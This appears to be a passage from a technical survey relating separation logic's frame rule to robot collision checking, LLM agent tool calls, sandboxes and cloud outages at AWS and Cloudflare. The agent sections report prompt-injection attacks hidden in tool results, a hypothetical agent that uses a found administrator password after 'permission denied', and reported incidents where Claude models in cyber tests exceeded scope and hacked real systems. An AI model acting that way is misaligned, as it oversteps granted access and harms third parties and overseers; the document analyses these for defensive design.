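In *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, Lee (2026) applies the heap model more literally, to computer-controlled cutting machines. Lee divides the workspace into small cubes, each with its own address, and marks each as tool, material, fixture or empty. A rapid move requires every cube along the path to be empty. A cut may also pass through material, which it turns into empty space. Suppose a clamp occupies positions 8 and 9 on a line, and a faulty program sends the tool from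 6 to 9. The path includes both of the clamp's cubes, so the proof fails before the machine moves.

Lee states the frame rule for these machines but does not prove that their commands are local. The check before a rapid move, as Lee defines it, is not local, because it faults unless the state consists of only the tool and its empty path. Adding a clamp on the far side of the machine therefore makes a successful check fault, which violates safety monotonicity. An easy repair is to make the check accept any state that contains the tool and its empty path.

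This model has no clock. If two tools need the same cubes, one must take ownership of the shared zone, do its work and leave the zone empty before the other can enter. The 2020 system is more flexible because a cart can move into a space while an arm is still clearing it. Lee gives worked examples but no experiments.

### Checking while the robots move

Much recent work checks for collisions while the robots are running. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing every place it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast the box by radio. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it stopped and hovered.

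The researchers tried to force collisions by sending all the drones to the same point. The system detected all 140 attempts, on average 3.2 seconds before the drones would have collided, although only about 60 per cent of the messages arrived. If each message has a 40 per cent chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. The chance would be higher if interference blocked several messages in a row.

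This method makes the drones safer but their actions less local. A drone may stop halfway to its destination if another drone comes near, which can't happen when it flies alone. The method therefore violates the frame property, like the command that caught a memory fault and did something else. A proof that a drone completes its mission alone carries over to a shared workspace only if the other drones stay far enough away.

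*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to robots guided by language models, in this case a four-legged robot with a camera and a small car without one. One model describes the camera's view and another proposes what the robots should do, but neither can issue a command. A conventional program predicts the region each robot could occupy over the next 1.5 seconds. It approves a command only if the robot's region avoids all obstacles, stays inside a corridor of free floor and does not overlap the other robot's region.

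The tests covered 1,953 decisions in about 65 seconds of operation, in a laboratory with speed limits and an emergency stop. That is too little to estimate how often rare failures occur. The program also relies on the first model's description of where the obstacles and free floor are, so its check will not catch the error if that model mistakes an obstacle for free floor.

Even a single robot may need a check on how its movements combine. *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026) deals with arms whose built-in reaching commands each work correctly but can cause a collision when combined. The planner enlarges every obstacle by the largest expected error in the arm's position, so the plan is safe as long as the actual error is no larger.

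None of these systems has clearly replaced the 2020 system or extended its separating conjunction. Lee works from the original separation logic, Phillips and colleagues build on methods for predicting where a machine can go, and neither paper cites the 2020 work. In another separate line of work, *Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* (Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer, 2023) shows how to build proofs about communicating physical systems from proofs about their parts, using a rule related to the assume-guarantee rule.

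### What the regions leave out

A geometric footprint covers collisions. A larger region can also allow for uncertainty about where things will be, such as an error in a robot's position or a dropped load. Suppose an arm moving at 1 m/s drops an object from a height of 1 metre. The object lands about 0.45 metres further on, so the arm's region has to extend at least that far, and further if the object could bounce or roll. This works only if the designer included the object in the state, as with the parcels in a truck. Each extension leaves less space for other robots.

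This approach soon becomes impractical for people who change course. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s could be anywhere within 2.25 metres after 1.5 seconds, and anywhere within 6 metres after four seconds, which may be most of a workshop. The robots therefore have to plan only a short way ahead and keep checking. Majumdar and colleagues can include moving obstacles by assuming a limit on their speed, but the proof depends on people keeping to that limit. Robots that avoid people may still hit each other. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes an earlier method that kept several robots away from a person but did not consider collisions between the robots.

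Robot arms can interfere by sharing a power supply, which a footprint made only of space cannot capture, however large the region. Suppose two arms in different rooms each draw 6 kilowatts from a circuit that can supply 10. Each arm works when the other is off, but together they trip the breaker. This violates safety monotonicity. It can be fixed in the same way as for the machine with room for only three memory cells, by including a share of the supply in each arm's state and requiring that the shares add up to no more than 10 kilowatts.

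Radio capacity is a similar shared resource. Phillips and colleagues calculated that the computer on each drone could handle the checks for a swarm of 3,968 drones, but they expect the radio network to become overloaded well below that number. An extra drone can delay the whole swarm's messages without coming near any other drone. The 2020 model leaves this out because its messages always arrive instantly.

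If vibration makes an arm sway by a millimetre, the designer can enlarge the arm's region by a millimetre. But vibration can also spoil a neighbouring machine's cut without any collision, so the state has to include how much vibration reaches each machine, and vibration from several machines can add up. Assume-guarantee contracts could set a limit for each machine, but a machine whose contract relies on its neighbour's limit has to be in the same group as that neighbour, so * can no longer separate the two.

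A tool can leave a region geometrically empty while the metal it has just cut is still hot enough to damage whatever comes next. To capture this, the state would have to record temperature as well as position, and keep recording it after the tool has gone.

### What enforces a claim on space

A robot that leaves its region keeps moving, whereas a program faults when it tries to use a memory cell it does not have. If the space the robot enters is empty at that moment, nobody may notice. Two solid bodies cannot occupy the same place, but only a collision stops them, and the proof was meant to rule out collisions. The commercial arm in the 2020 experiments can detect a collision through its motors, but only after it has hit something.

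Each robot therefore needs something else to keep it in its region. The 2020 system relies on a proof made in advance and on controllers accurate enough to follow the planned path. The drones rely on radio messages and on being able to stop in time. For the robots that follow language models, a program checks each command and withholds any that fail.

A program can also give up its memory when it finishes, but a robot always takes up space. The language of Majumdar and colleagues therefore has no command for ending a program. A robot that has finished its work stands still indefinitely and keeps its footprint. A drone's claim, by contrast, expires after four seconds unless the drone renews it.

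Memory cells also need physical protection from each other, as Rowhammer shows, but a chip's manufacturer builds in that protection for every program that runs on it. In a workshop, someone has to choose safety margins for the particular robots, loads and floor, and check them again when any of these change.

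## Tool calls by language-model agents

A robot in a shared workshop works inside a region a designer has reserved for it. For an agent that acts through tool calls, the nearest equivalent is whatever the call names, such as a file, a mailbox or a branch of a code repository. But people attach other programs to these resources, and a call that changes one resource can start several programs.

### Pushing a commit

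A commit is a recorded set of changes to a software project, and a branch is a label that points to a commit. Pushing sends a commit to the server that holds the shared copy of the project and moves the label to it. Suppose an agent looks after an online shop. It corrects a price, records the correction as commit B, and pushes B to the branch main, which until then pointed to commit A. The shop's developers have set up some common automation, so the push has these effects:

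| Part of the effect | In this example |
|---|---|
| What the call names | The repository, the branch main and commit B |
| What it writes | Commit B, on the repository server, and the label main, which moves from A to B |
| What it sets off | A run of the project's tests on another machine; if they pass, a deployment that replaces the live website with version B; an email to every developer who follows the repository |

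The specification of the push is short:

> {main ↦ A} push B {main ↦ B}

Let site ↦ A mean that the live website runs version A. With the website as the frame, the frame rule gives

> {main ↦ A * site ↦ A} push B {main ↦ B * site ↦ A}.

This is probably true when the call returns, because the tests take a few minutes. A quarter of an hour later it is false.

One could still defend the rule by treating the deployment as a separate command with its own triple. The push is then local, and the derived triple correctly describes the state at the moment the push returns. But the shop's owner can't use this triple to determine whether customers are about to see a different price.

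If the footprint instead includes the website and the inboxes, it must also include the automation settings, because they determine what follows a push. Anyone who can edit those settings can enlarge the footprint without changing the agent or the tool. The effects also differ in how long they last, since a second push can restore the old website but cannot unsend the emails.

The push also violates safety monotonicity. It succeeds in a repository without restrictions but fails if someone adds a rule that only reviewers may push to main. To repair this, the small state has to record that no such rule exists, as it did for the Petri net's empty places.

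Practising on a copy of the repository would not reveal any of this, because the copy has no automation and the server's reply to the push could be the same in both cases. The zeroing command likewise looks harmless in a heap with one cell.

### What tools declare about their effects

Many agents learn about their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers tools, and the client, which is the program that runs the agent, lists and calls them. The software kits for building clients and servers have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

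A server can attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. The schema of the Model Context Protocol defines them as follows:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the server gives none |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
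| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | True |

These definitions are in the current version, dated 28 July 2026, for which the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the annotations. The defaults are cautious, since a client should assume that an unannotated tool can destroy things and interact with any outside system.

Two of the annotations amount to claims about what stays unchanged. If readOnlyHint is true, the tool's whole environment can be in the frame. If openWorldHint is false, the tool's "domain of interaction is closed", so anything outside that domain can be in the frame. The schema's examples are a memory tool for a closed domain and web search for an open one.

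However, openWorldHint cannot record where the domain ends. According to a March blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine. The developer of a push tool for an in-house repository server could reasonably set openWorldHint to false, even though a push to main changes a public website. The annotation also applies to the tool as a whole, so a push to a scratch branch that nobody uses gets the same value as a push to main.

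The server supplies the annotations for its own tools, and the protocol does not check them, so a server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only. When the developers were discussing the original proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers settled on calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust it unless they trust the server.

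Even when the server is trusted, a tool's annotation can be wrong about the effects of a push. An honest and careful developer may not know what automation a customer has attached to a repository, so the annotation may correctly describe what the tool writes but not what that write triggers.

Clients use annotations mainly to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee. It lists five open proposals for new annotations. A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies is considering whether to evaluate some annotations when a tool is called.

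Another change in the July version does bring tool calls closer to memory commands. In earlier versions, a server could keep a session with each client, so the effect of a call could depend on information that was not in the call. The new version removes these sessions. A server that needs to keep data between calls now issues an identifier, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument. The call therefore identifies the stored state it depends on, much as a memory command names an address. The identifier covers what the call reads from the server's record of the exchange, but not the call's effects elsewhere.

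### Learned preconditions and effects

Several groups proposed richer descriptions of tools in 2026. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to write a contract for each tool, which lists the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk level and, optionally, a cost. For instance, a tool that updates a calendar event requires the event's identifier and produces an updated event. At each step, a filter uses the contracts to show the agent only a tool that it can use now and that brings it closer to its goal.

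They tested this on 100 invented tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. Documentation was not enough to learn from. It might state that a calendar search returns a list of events, when the next tool needs one event's identifier. With contracts learned from documentation, the filter showed the right next tool in 84.1 per cent of 283 steps. Adding records of the state before and after each call raised this to 100 per cent. The researchers then ran the tasks with four language models:

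| How the tools were chosen | Tools shown per step | Tasks completed | Wrong tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 77.5% | 1.46 |
| Best five matches by keyword | 5 | 62.0% | 2.27 |
| Handwritten contracts | 1 | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| Learned contracts | 1 | 98.0% | 0.02 |

These contracts state only what a tool adds, with no field for what it removes or leaves unchanged. One could assume, as classical planners do, that everything unlisted stays the same, but the experiments could not test this because Babu and Iyer simulated the tools' results instead of running the tools. They note that real tools have side effects that are hard to model. The method also assumes a fixed vocabulary of facts. If "the website has changed" is not in the vocabulary, no number of recorded pushes will add it to the contract.

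### Rules about sequences of calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a system that checks the order, arguments and number of an agent's tool calls. A contract pairs an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For example, a guarantee might require an approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If an agent with approval proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent's monitor blocks the call before the tool runs. The monitor is an ordinary program with no language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same result.

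The researchers tested it on customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, with 40 tasks in each. Some tasks were permitted under the organisation's written procedure and others were forbidden:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
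| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model as the agent, the prompt alone blocked 45 per cent of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. The researchers wrote the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring, so the results show that the monitor enforces known rules well but leave open how often people would write the right rules.

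A ContrAgent contract describes neither what a tool changes nor what it leaves alone. The shop's owner could require passing tests and a person's approval before any push to main. That rule would prevent unapproved deployments without mentioning deployment, but only because the owner already knew that a push leads to one. The monitor can also withhold a tool's result from the agent if the result violates an assumption, but the tool has already run by then, and withholding the result does not undo what it did.

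### Proofs about everything a tool might do

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) comes closest to separation logic. In this system, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof with every call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

In the running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows disclosure of the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so no valid proof exists and the call does not run. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock does not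 have to detect the conflict of interest or the malicious email to block these calls.

Each tool comes with a model, a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if the system might pass through state s′ during a call with input i that starts in state s. The agent must prove two things about every starting state that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see:

1. The model allows at least one s′.
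2. Every s′ that the model allows satisfies the contract.

Without the first condition, a call outside the model's scope would pass trivially, because there would be no s′ to check. Fault avoidance has a similar role in separation logic.

The model may contain states that never occur, but it must contain every state that can, including those caused by outsiders during the call. For example, prices may change, mail may arrive, or a hotel may cancel. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that if the models meet this requirement and several other assumptions hold, the contract is satisfied at every instant, even when the agent is malicious. They have formalised the framework in the proof assistant Lean.

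An upper limit on what can change is also a statement about what cannot. Let Sent be the record of which documents have gone to which recipients. Their simple model for sending document d to recipient r is

> Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)}.

This allows at most one new entry, so the record keeps its old entries and nobody except r receives anything. Contract2Tool's list of effects may be incomplete, so it doesn't support conclusions like these.

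This model constrains only Sent, so it allows every other part of the state to change arbitrarily. That is the opposite of the common sense law of inertia. If a proof needs the budget to stay the same when an email is sent, the model must include that condition, which is again a frame axiom. The framework adds some frame axioms automatically. When a designer extends a set of tools with a new record z, the existing tools' models gain the condition z′ = z.

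Combining two existing sets of tools is harder. Suppose one set handles payments and the other handles bookings. A merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking call is running, so the payment records can change even though the two sets have no fields in common. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require only that any change to the payment records during the booking call could also have happened if the agent had merely waited. This condition is weaker than the frame rule's because the frame may change, as long as the call doesn't cause the change. The condition also needs a separate argument for each combination of tool sets, whereas separation logic proves the frame property once, for all programs built from local commands.

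The same approach would work for the push. As soon as the call runs, a model could record that the website may switch to version B at any later time. If the contract allows only reviewed code on the website, the agent would have to prove, before pushing, that B has been reviewed. The designer still has to know about the deployment, because if the model omits it, the proofs will succeed but the conclusion about the website will be false.

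### Errors that do not stop the agent

None of these papers compares agents with heap commands. The comparison below and the next one, about surrounding text, are inferences from how agents work.

Agent software usually passes errors back to the model. Under the Model Context Protocol schema, servers should report a tool's errors inside its result so that the model can see them and "self-correct". A ContrAgent rejection can include advice such as "call check_policy first". The Airlock returns its reason for rejecting a call so that the agent can fix the call or change its plan.

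Suppose the shop's agent lacks permission to push to main. It tries, receives the message "permission denied", finds no other way and reports that it failed. The label main still points to A. If the agent's surroundings also include a file containing an administrator's password, it receives the same message, looks for another route, finds the password and pushes B. No run without the file ends with main pointing to B, so the agent violates the frame property, as does a command that catches a memory fault and then does something else.

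This could happen even if each call were local, because the agent continues after an error, whereas a fault ends a sequence of ordinary memory commands.

Some errors are not a problem, because the agent can correct them in the same way whatever else is present. In one of the schema's examples, a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past. Nothing else in the environment changes that, just as extra memory makes no difference to a division by zero. With "permission denied" or "file not found", however, something elsewhere might supply what is missing. A client could let the model retry after an error like the rejected date and stop the run after a missing permission or file. This would prevent some useful work, since an agent that cannot find a file often only needs to look in the next folder.

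Agents also respond to refusals in different ways. In ContrAgent's healthcare tasks, the agent could retry after a block but did not, and its completion rate on permitted tasks fell from 90 to 83 per cent. The Airlock's guarantee does not depend on the agent's reaction, because it covers every sequence of requests, and whatever the agent tries next also needs a proof.

### Text that the agent happens to read

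The command y := [10] depends on one cell, while a language model's next action can depend on all the text in its context, including the user's request, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. Adding irrelevant text to the context can therefore change what the agent does.

Programs often act directly on a language model's output. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. Of the outputs, 48 per cent either decided what the program did next or ran as code, and 73 per cent of those never reached a person.

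The frame property as defined for memory is not much use for measuring the effect of added text. A model picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. If no word has a probability of zero, anything the agent does in a crowded context was also possible in a bare one, and the property holds for this step. But hardly any useful triple is true of such an agent, because in some run, however unlikely, it would do the wrong thing. We need to measure how far the added text shifts the probabilities.

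Babu and Iyer's experiment gives some evidence that models make worse tool calls when more tools are listed. The models completed 98 per cent of the tasks when shown one well-chosen tool and 77.5 per cent when shown all 100, although the useful tool was there in both cases. Listing the other 99 changed nothing in itself, yet wrong calls rose from 0.02 to 1.46 per task.

However, the comparison overstates the effect of irrelevant text, because the researchers deliberately included near-duplicates and plausible distractors, and a model that sees only one tool doesn't have to choose between tools. The amount of text is also not the only factor. The keyword filter showed far fewer tools than the unfiltered list but did worse, perhaps because it sometimes left out the tool the agent needed.

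Text written to mislead an agent has a larger effect. In older published test runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and other tool results diverted the agent in 47.7 per cent of attacks. The ContrAgent monitor blocks calls aimed at a target that came from a tool result and was not part of the task. In a replay of these runs, it reduced the share of successful attacks to 11.1 per cent. Across 22 models, the share fell from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call, for example because the agent merely abandoned its task.

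The tools available in a session determine how much harm a diverted agent can do. The software developer Simon Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. The Model Context Protocol post describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. Searching emails may be safe in one session but dangerous in another that also has a tool for sending messages, so a proof about the first session would not carry over to the second.

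One could restore locality by counting the whole context as part of the footprint. Anything the model has not seen could then be in the frame, and filters like Babu and Iyer's would shrink the footprint. But many tools return whatever is there. A call that reads the inbox, for example, returns every new message, so adding a message to the inbox also adds it to the context. Like the command that zeroes every cell, such a call has no fixed footprint.

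### The sandbox as an imposed footprint

An operator can impose a footprint on an agent, instead of working out what it is, by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network connections and passwords a program can reach. The agent may still attempt anything, but attempts to reach beyond the sandbox fail.

Weng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of limit, which differ in strength. A program can state the limit in the prompt, check the model's output in code, or withhold the capability to break the limit. A limit stated in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows someone else's instructions, and a check fails if it has a bug. The third kind, such as a sandbox, does not depend on the model's behaviour.

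They also worked out what each model call should guarantee from a description of its function that left out the existing checks, then compared these guarantees with the code. Only 5.3 per cent of the calls met all of their guarantees, although 82 per cent had some check both before and after the call. One coding agent, Codewhale, ran any model reply that contained a certain kind of code block, without approval or a sandbox, although its documentation described the feature as "sandboxed". The researchers identified 60 mechanisms through which missing constraints might cause harm and got 38 to work. A small fix in the code stopped all 38.

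Proof-Carrying Contracts explicitly assumes that the agent is isolated, meaning that it can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock has accepted. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or a lightweight virtual machine with no network route, except to the model's provider if the contract allows it. They then prove that anything that can happen during a tool call with an agent present can also happen during the same call with no agent running. This resembles the frame property in that it matches every run of a larger system with a run of a smaller one. But the result follows from the assumed isolation, and the proof does not establish that any particular sandbox provides it.

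A sandbox limits what the agent can act on directly, but not all the changes that follow. If the push tool is available inside the sandbox, a push will still change the website and send the emails. The operator must either remove the tool, which makes the agent less useful, or accept all the effects of using it.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which a sandbox lacked the boundary people thought it had. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests that required them to break into computers, which is acceptable in a simulated network where every computer is part of the test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, covers four incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built all four tests. The models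 had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the open internet.

In the frame rule's terms, the small state was the simulated network and the frame was everyone else's computers. The rule requires the two to be separate, and the testers relied on that separation, but it did not exist. An action that would have stayed within the test in the intended setting therefore reached outside it. The failure was in the assumption of separation, not in the rule, as it is when a memory chip's rows disturb each other.

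A working internet connection produces no error, so nothing like a memory fault exposed the mistake. Telling the models that they were in a simulation described a boundary but did not create one, and it gave them a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise.

The misconfiguration only partly explains the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A more cautious model might have stopped when it noticed signs that the systems were real. That would have reduced the damage, but the boundary would still have been missing.

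Anthropic took some time to establish which tests had been affected. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. This search found three incidents, which spanned six test runs according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). It missed a set of transcripts in which models also had access, including the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe.

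The small fraction of six runs in 141,000 does not measure how well the models behave when a boundary is missing. The 141,000 were runs in which access was thought possible, and the number in which a model actually had access and a reason to use it could be far smaller.

The rate is clearer in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected. Only the task's intended scope therefore separated the test from the rest of the world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond that scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. As in the other four incidents, the model ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's general releases, so the rate in ordinary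 use may be much lower.

An operator can check a network boundary before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox. Proof-Carrying Contracts has a similar first step, in which both parties verify which software the Airlock is running. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

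## Cloud outages: local changes in connected services

A push to a code repository may trigger a few programs, but services in a large cloud depend on each other in long chains, and one changed record can disrupt more than a hundred of them. This happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025. A smaller chain of the same kind took down much of Cloudflare's network a month later.

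The change at AWS came from conventional automation, and the one at Cloudflare came from a planned database update. Both changes were authorized, and neither involved an AI agent. The outages are relevant because any actor with the same access, including an AI agent, could have made the same changes, and the connected services would have failed in the same way.

### An empty record in Northern Virginia

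DynamoDB is a database that AWS customers use and many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. AWS groups its data centres into Regions, and *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that keeps DynamoDB's DNS record up to date in the Northern Virginia Region. A Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines to use. Three Enactors, each in a different group of data centres, copy the latest plan into the DNS.

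Late on 19 October, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
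4. The second Enactor, which was clearing out old plans, deleted the one that the first had just applied. This removed every address from the record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could repair the record. From 11:48 pm Pacific time, programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB in that Region.

Separation logic's concurrency rule guards against this kind of race by requiring parallel processes to have separate states. AWS ran the Enactors independently, but they all wrote to the same record. Each write was a transaction, which kept simultaneous updates from mixing, but the transaction did not include the earlier check. That check would have been reliable only if nothing else could change the record before the first Enactor wrote to it.

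### How the failure spread

EC2, which rents out virtual computers called instances, failed next. One of its programs holds a lease on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes, a process that depends on DynamoDB. As the leases began to expire, instances already running stayed healthy, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

Engineers restored the DNS record at 2:25 am. By then so many leases had expired that the program could not renew them before the attempts timed out. It put the failed attempts back in the queue and made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the program's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

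New instances could now start, but another program had a backlog of network settings to send them, so some instances had no working connection. The load balancers, which spread requests over many machines, ran health checks on new instances before the settings had arrived, and the checks sometimes failed even though the machines were healthy. Machines that failed a check dropped out of service and came back when they next passed one. The extra work slowed the checks, which set off an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 am, and the connection errors stopped.

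Several other services failed twice, first because of DynamoDB and later because of EC2 or the load balancers:

| Service | What it was missing | Period affected (Pacific time) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | Its DNS record | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | 2 h 52 min |
| EC2 | Leases, then network settings | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | 14 h 2 min |
| Load balancers | Reliable health checks | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | 8 h 39 min |
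| Lambda, which runs customers' code on request | DynamoDB, then load balancers and new instances | 11:51 pm to 2:15 pm | 14 h 24 min |
| Connect, which runs call centres | DynamoDB, then load balancers and Lambda | 11:56 pm to 1:20 pm | 13 h 24 min |
| Redshift, a database for analysis | DynamoDB, then replacement instances | 11:47 pm to 4:05 am on 21 October | 28 h 18 min |

These are upper bounds, and many customers recovered sooner. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 141 AWS services were affected. Outside AWS, the messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*.

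The record was empty for 2 hours and 37 minutes, but most of the disruption came after engineers restored it. Engineers call a failure metastable if it continues after its trigger has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, which found that such failures accounted for at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. The failure of EC2's lease program fits the definition. Writing the old value back into a heap cell completely undoes the change, but at AWS, besides restoring the record, people had to limit requests, restart machines and turn off a safety mechanism.

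### A configuration file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out unwanted bots. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change, which was meant to improve security, let database users see the descriptions of some underlying tables they could already access.

One program used these descriptions to build a configuration file for bot detection. It looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database, so it now also retrieved the columns of the underlying tables. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots. The new file listed more than 200, and Cloudflare's traffic-routing software crashed because it had reserved memory for at most 200.

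Both conditions for locality failed here. The query returned all visible matching columns, so making more tables visible changed its result, which violates the frame property. The routing software worked with a small file but faulted with a larger one, which violates safety monotonicity, as does a command that faults when more than three cells exist.

An older version of the routing software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots could also turn away people. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

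The crash also affected Workers KV, a storage service, and Access, a login service. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, stopped loading, so most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings. At about 13:05, engineers made Workers KV and Access bypass the failing software, which reduced their errors. Most traffic recovered by 14:30, after engineers replaced the file with an earlier version. The last services recovered at 17:06.

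### Systems that share components

The frame rule is of little use for connected services if it applies only when they share nothing. *Minimalistic System Modelling* (Galmiche, Lang and Pym, 2024) proposes rules that also cover systems that share parts.

In this model, each component has a set of possible behaviours. A behaviour can be a single value or a whole history of events. A system is a set of overall behaviours, with a function that maps each one to the behaviour of every component. The interface of two systems is the set of components they share. Two behaviours, one from each system, are compatible if they agree on every shared component. A composition of the two systems is free if every compatible pair can occur, so the systems restrict each other only through the interface.

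For example, suppose the DynamoDB system has one component, the DNS record, which can be full or empty. The launch system has two components, the record and the launches, and two behaviours: the record is full and launches succeed, or the record is empty and launches fail. The interface is the record. The free composition also has two behaviours, because the record must be in the same state in both systems.

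Galmiche and colleagues prove several principles for reasoning about such compositions. The simplest requires an empty interface, such as the one between streams of writes to two separate sets of memory addresses. Any statement in the researchers' logic that is true of one system alone is then also true in its free composition with the other. Galmiche and colleagues note that this is a frame rule if the statement encodes a Hoare triple.

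When systems do share components, one can use a guarantee about their interface. Suppose one system ensures that α is true at the interface, and a second satisfies β whenever α is true. Then β is true in any larger system that contains both. Here α may mention only shared components, and β only components of the second system. In their example, a thermometer records only temperatures from 0 to 10 °C, and a second system converts its readings to Fahrenheit. Without examining how the thermometer works inside, one can conclude that the combined system records only temperatures from 32 to 50 °F.

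There is also a principle for failures. If the first system can violate α, and a violation of α always makes β false in the second, then their free composition can violate β. The principle requires the interface to be an input to the second system, meaning that the second system has a behaviour matching anything that can happen at the interface. Otherwise the violation of α might be incompatible with everything the second system does and never occur in the composition. If β is about all of a system's behaviours, the principle also requires β to have a restricted logical form.

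In the DynamoDB example, let α be "the record is full" and β be "launches succeed". The record can be empty, so α is not guaranteed and we cannot conclude that launches always succeed. The record is an input to the launch system, because that system has one behaviour for a full record and another for an empty one. It follows from the principle for failures that launches can fail even though nothing is wrong with the launch system itself.

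Now suppose the designer leaves the record out of the launch system and gives the system only one behaviour, in which launches succeed. The interface is then empty, and the frame rule leads to the false conclusion that launches succeed whatever happens to the record. As with Rowhammer, the theorem is correct, and the error is in the model, which omits a behaviour of the real launch system.

### What the declared interfaces left out

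AWS already knew that its services depended on DynamoDB. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier DynamoDB failure that also affected services that depended on it.

The clearest missing dependency was in Redshift. For about an hour and a half, customers in every Region who logged in with IAM user credentials, a common type of login, could not run queries. Redshift was looking up their user groups through an identity service in Northern Virginia, even when their data was in Europe or Asia. AWS calls this a defect. Someone who modelled Redshift in Frankfurt as sharing no components with Northern Virginia would not have noticed the mistake while the identity service was working. Customers who logged in with local Redshift accounts were unaffected because their queries did not use that service.

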